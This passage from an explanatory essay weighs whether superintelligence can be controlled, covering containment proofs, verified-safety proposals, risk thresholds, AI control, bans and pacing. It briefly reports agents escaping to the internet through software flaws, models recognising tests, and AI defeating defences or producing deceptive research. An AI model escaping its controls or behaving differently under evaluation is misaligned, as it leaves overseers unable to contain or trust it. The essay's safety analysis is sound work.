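Some researchers have looked for a stronger argument, a mathematical proof that nobody can control a superintelligence. Their argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend this result to harm. They imagine a perfect checker that reads any program and reports whether it would harm people. They then add a harmful instruction to the end of an arbitrary program. The combined program harms people only if the original program stops, so the perfect checker could tell whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there can't be a perfect checker. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that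 it could run any program.

They accept that an imperfect checker could still be useful, and write that in the best case people would have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Even taken at face value, then, the proof is consistent with reducing the risk a great deal.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, objects that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, while developers care about particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. CSER adds that developers could in principle build even a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

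Today's agents are not built that way, since much of their value lies in writing and running new code. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who must decide whether to let each one run and support each decision with evidence a machine can check. If the rule is never to perform some forbidden action, the gatekeeper can prove a violation by running the program until it happens. But no gatekeeper can prove every safe program safe, because however long a program has run, its next step might be the forbidden one.

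One of the paper's examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A program searches for an even number that breaks the rule, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe only if the conjecture is true, so nobody can certify it as safe without proving the conjecture.

Programs like this are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% performed the forbidden action, and watching each program for 128 steps caught all of those. But when a program was written to defeat a particular gatekeeper, every gatekeeper that took a shortcut failed, and only the one that ran the program for its full allotted time succeeded. A test's success on ordinary programs is therefore little evidence that it will work on a program whose author has studied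 the test.

Gatekeepers can avoid the problem by accepting only types of program that they can prove safe, though this means rejecting many harmless programs. Some operating systems already screen additions to their core this way. Gatekeepers can also let a program run and block any forbidden action it attempts. For example, a computer with no network connection can't send out a file, so nobody has to predict whether its programs will try. Neither method helps much with harm that has no clear definition, such as persuasive but bad advice.

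Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes more broadly that the best anyone can hope for is "safer" AI, never completely safe AI. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that people call something "impossible" both when it has been proved impossible and when they can't see any way to do it. The proofs from computability theory show only that no checker can judge every program correctly. Nobody has yet proved that a controllable superintelligence is impossible, so that claim still rests on not seeing a way to build one.

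### Could a mathematical proof guarantee safety?

Developers could design AI systems from the start to make safety proofs feasible, instead of checking arbitrary programs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

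For example, an AI might control the gates of a dam. The specification could require the water to stay below the top of the dam. The world model would describe how fast the gates move and how much water can flow in, say up to 1,000 cubic metres a second. A proof would then cover every pattern of inflow up to that limit, which is a great advantage over red-teaming, because testers would never try most of those patterns. But if a storm brings 1,200 cubic metres a second, or a log jams a gate, the dam may overflow even though the proof is correct.

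Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the model accumulate. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a probability of safety of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, a proof covering 10,000 steps guarantees only a 37% chance of safety. If the chance of error is 1 in a million, the guarantee rises to 99%. The true chance of safety may be higher in both cases, but the proof can't show that.

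Engineers can model a dam well because it has few moving parts and they understand how water behaves. People, economies and living cells are much harder to model. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that biology and chemistry have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that a proof would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that one formal verification proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

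The difficulty of a proof depends on what it has to show. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Proving that a machine can't make anything on a list of forbidden sequences requires no model of the human body, but proving that nothing it makes could ever hurt anyone would require an extraordinarily detailed one.

Supporters of formal safety guarantees give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model would lead to a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. This works only for errors that someone has thought to allow for. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues more generally that if the whole range of models under consideration is wrong, a plan can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. The second reply is that an AI system dangerous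 enough to carry out complicated plans would itself need accurate predictions, which suggests that accurate models are possible. But an AI might predict the world well without people being able to extract or check the model it uses. The third reply, which is the most convincing, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, so it is better to write them down. Engineers can then check each assumption and monitor whether it still holds.

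Proofs used to be the bottleneck, because few engineers could write them and each took a huge amount of work. AI agents can now write very large proofs that a computer checks. People don't have to trust the agent or understand the proof. They only have to trust the checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long. But writing proofs faster doesn't make the world model more accurate. Developers could have an AI learn the model from data, but *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that they would then have to check that model against reality.

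The specification can also be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when software translates plain-language requirements into formal logic, the result usually has correct grammar but often the wrong meaning. A company might ask for a proof that an agent will never delete customer records, and get one that doesn't cover overwriting them. Dung and Mai add that a provably safe system might perform so much worse than its competitors that nobody would use it.

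Britain's research-funding agency ARIA had planned to fund specialised AI systems for this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. ARIA (2025) announced that it would concentrate on mathematical tools instead, because the leading AI models had improved faster than it expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes a toolkit that large groups of AI agents could use to produce verified work. The programme has also moved its main applications from physical systems to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Proofs suit cybersecurity better than physical systems because people wrote the software and can describe exactly what it does.

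Even formally verified software runs on physical machines, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into such systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Wider use of proofs would still be valuable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) accepts that formal verification can't eliminate all risks, but proposes using it to show that an agent can operate only in approved systems and that limits on outgoing data hold. Such a proof for OpenAI's shared software service might have ruled out the flaws through which the company's agents reached the internet, but it would not have changed the decision to let the run continue after an alarm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise lists safety by design as one line of research among many, including work on assembling large systems from small verified parts.

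### How much risk is tolerable?

Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people can never reduce the risks of AI to precisely zero, but can make them "very small" with the right choices. He runs a company that profits from building AI, but people in many other dangerous industries think the same way. If the risk can't be eliminated, someone has to decide what level is acceptable.

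British safety regulators, for example, divide risks into three bands. A risk above an upper limit is intolerable whatever its benefits, and one below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For a member of the public living near a hazardous site, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year and the lower limit is 1 in a million.

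These limits would be far too loose for a catastrophe that could kill everyone at once. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of human extinction would just meet the upper limit on risk to each individual, but it would mean an expected 800,000 deaths a year and a 1% chance of extinction within a century. Regulators already set stricter limits for accidents that could kill many people, and a limit for extinction would have to be stricter still.

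Who sets the limit also matters, because the risk extends beyond the people who benefit most from AI. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should set it through collective deliberation. Regulators would then need evidence that a developer meets it, but a rating such as Anthropic's "low" can't be compared with a numerical limit.

Yampolskiy rejects this approach, writing of threats to human existence that "there is no such thing as partial safety". As a statement about probability, this is wrong, because cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 1% prevents it in nine out of ten cases where it would otherwise happen. But he may reasonably think that a 1% risk is still far too high to accept for the benefits of AI.

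### Buying time, banning superintelligence or slowing down

Some researchers value layered defences mainly as a way to gain time. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2024 that AI companies should make sure their models couldn't cause a catastrophe even if the models tried to. They did not expect this to work for vastly superhuman systems, but hoped that, in the meantime, people could safely use the controlled models for work including alignment research. This fits the view that barriers work only within a limited range of capability. Yampolskiy also regards restrictions on what an AI can do as temporary at best.

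The value of the extra time depends on how developers use it. If the defences hold the risk to 0.5% a year and researchers solve alignment in ten years, the total risk over that period is about 5%. But if developers spend those years mainly on making AI more capable, their systems may become able to defeat the defences before alignment is solved.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think nobody should take that gamble. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Developers can test their defences only on AI systems too weak to defeat them, so the defences would have to work the first time they faced a system that was strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach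 after launch. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a wider group who also believe that nobody could regain control of an unaligned superintelligence once someone had switched it on.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would put a version of this position into law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Limiting the ban to superintelligence could avoid this problem, but the ban could then come too late, because developers might not recognise the dangerous system until they had built it.

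A ban would not eliminate the risk either. A government or company could break it in secret, and this will get easier as better training methods reduce the computing power that developers need. The case for a ban therefore depends on how it compares with the alternatives. If there were a 10% chance that someone would break the ban and cause a catastrophe, a ban would be much worse than layered defences that failed 1% of the time, but much better than defences that failed half the time. People who disagree about a ban mostly disagree about how likely the ban and the defences are to fail.

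Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes developers can build it safely. He wants to slow development enough for safeguards to keep up. His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced development. The speed limit might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

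A fixed wait would give developers time to find problems, but it might end before they had solved them. A 90-day wait, for example, would be three months too short if a new model's monitors needed six months of work. Developers could instead wait until the safeguards passed agreed tests, but it is harder to tell whether safeguards have passed when models recognise that they are being tested. Dung and Mai also favour slower development if safety techniques turn out to fail together.

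Pacing has influential supporters, but no law requires it. In September, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development as safety concerns grow* that major developers backed Amodei's first call to slow down, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that by December Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Without a law, each company has a reason to shorten its own wait when a rival catches up.

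### Do partial defences create false confidence?

Defences that reduce risk without eliminating it could lead to the overcompensation that Sagan described. If a better sandbox halves the risk of each dangerous experiment and the company then runs three times as many, the total risk rises by half. Figures for individual safeguards can also mislead managers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes an experiment with transaction-handling agents in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result. A report that a monitor had stopped 95% of unsafe actions would have been too reassuring.

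Work on defences could also take people and money away from alignment. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that research on controlling misaligned AI addresses only a small part of the danger. In his view, a greater danger is that early AI systems will produce alignment research that looks convincing but is wrong, and that people will rely on it when they build a superintelligence. Barriers would do little to prevent this, because the early systems wouldn't have to escape or deceive anyone.

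Whether shifting effort helps depends on how much each kind of work achieves. In this illustration, a catastrophe happens only if alignment fails and then the defences fail too.

| How people divide their effort | Alignment fails | Defences then fail | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| More on defences, with a large improvement | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
| More on defences, with a small improvement | 20% | 8% | 1.6% |
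| More on defences, against an AI that can defeat them all | 20% | 100% | 20% |

The first three rows also illustrate the main reply to the objection. If alignment fails 10% of the time, defences that stop 90% of the resulting catastrophes cut the risk from 10% to 1%. Achieving the same reduction through alignment alone would require a failure rate of 1%, and researchers don't yet know how to check whether they have reached it. In the last row, the same defences are worthless, and the effort spent on them has doubled the risk.

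Work on defences doesn't always compete with alignment research. Much of it needs security engineers, who would not otherwise be doing alignment research. Alignment researchers can also learn from defences what they have to fix, as when OpenAI traced its agents' behaviour back to rewards in training. But a company learns this way only if it treats each escape or alarm as evidence about the model as well as a gap to close. OpenAI did not do this when it made its first repair in July.
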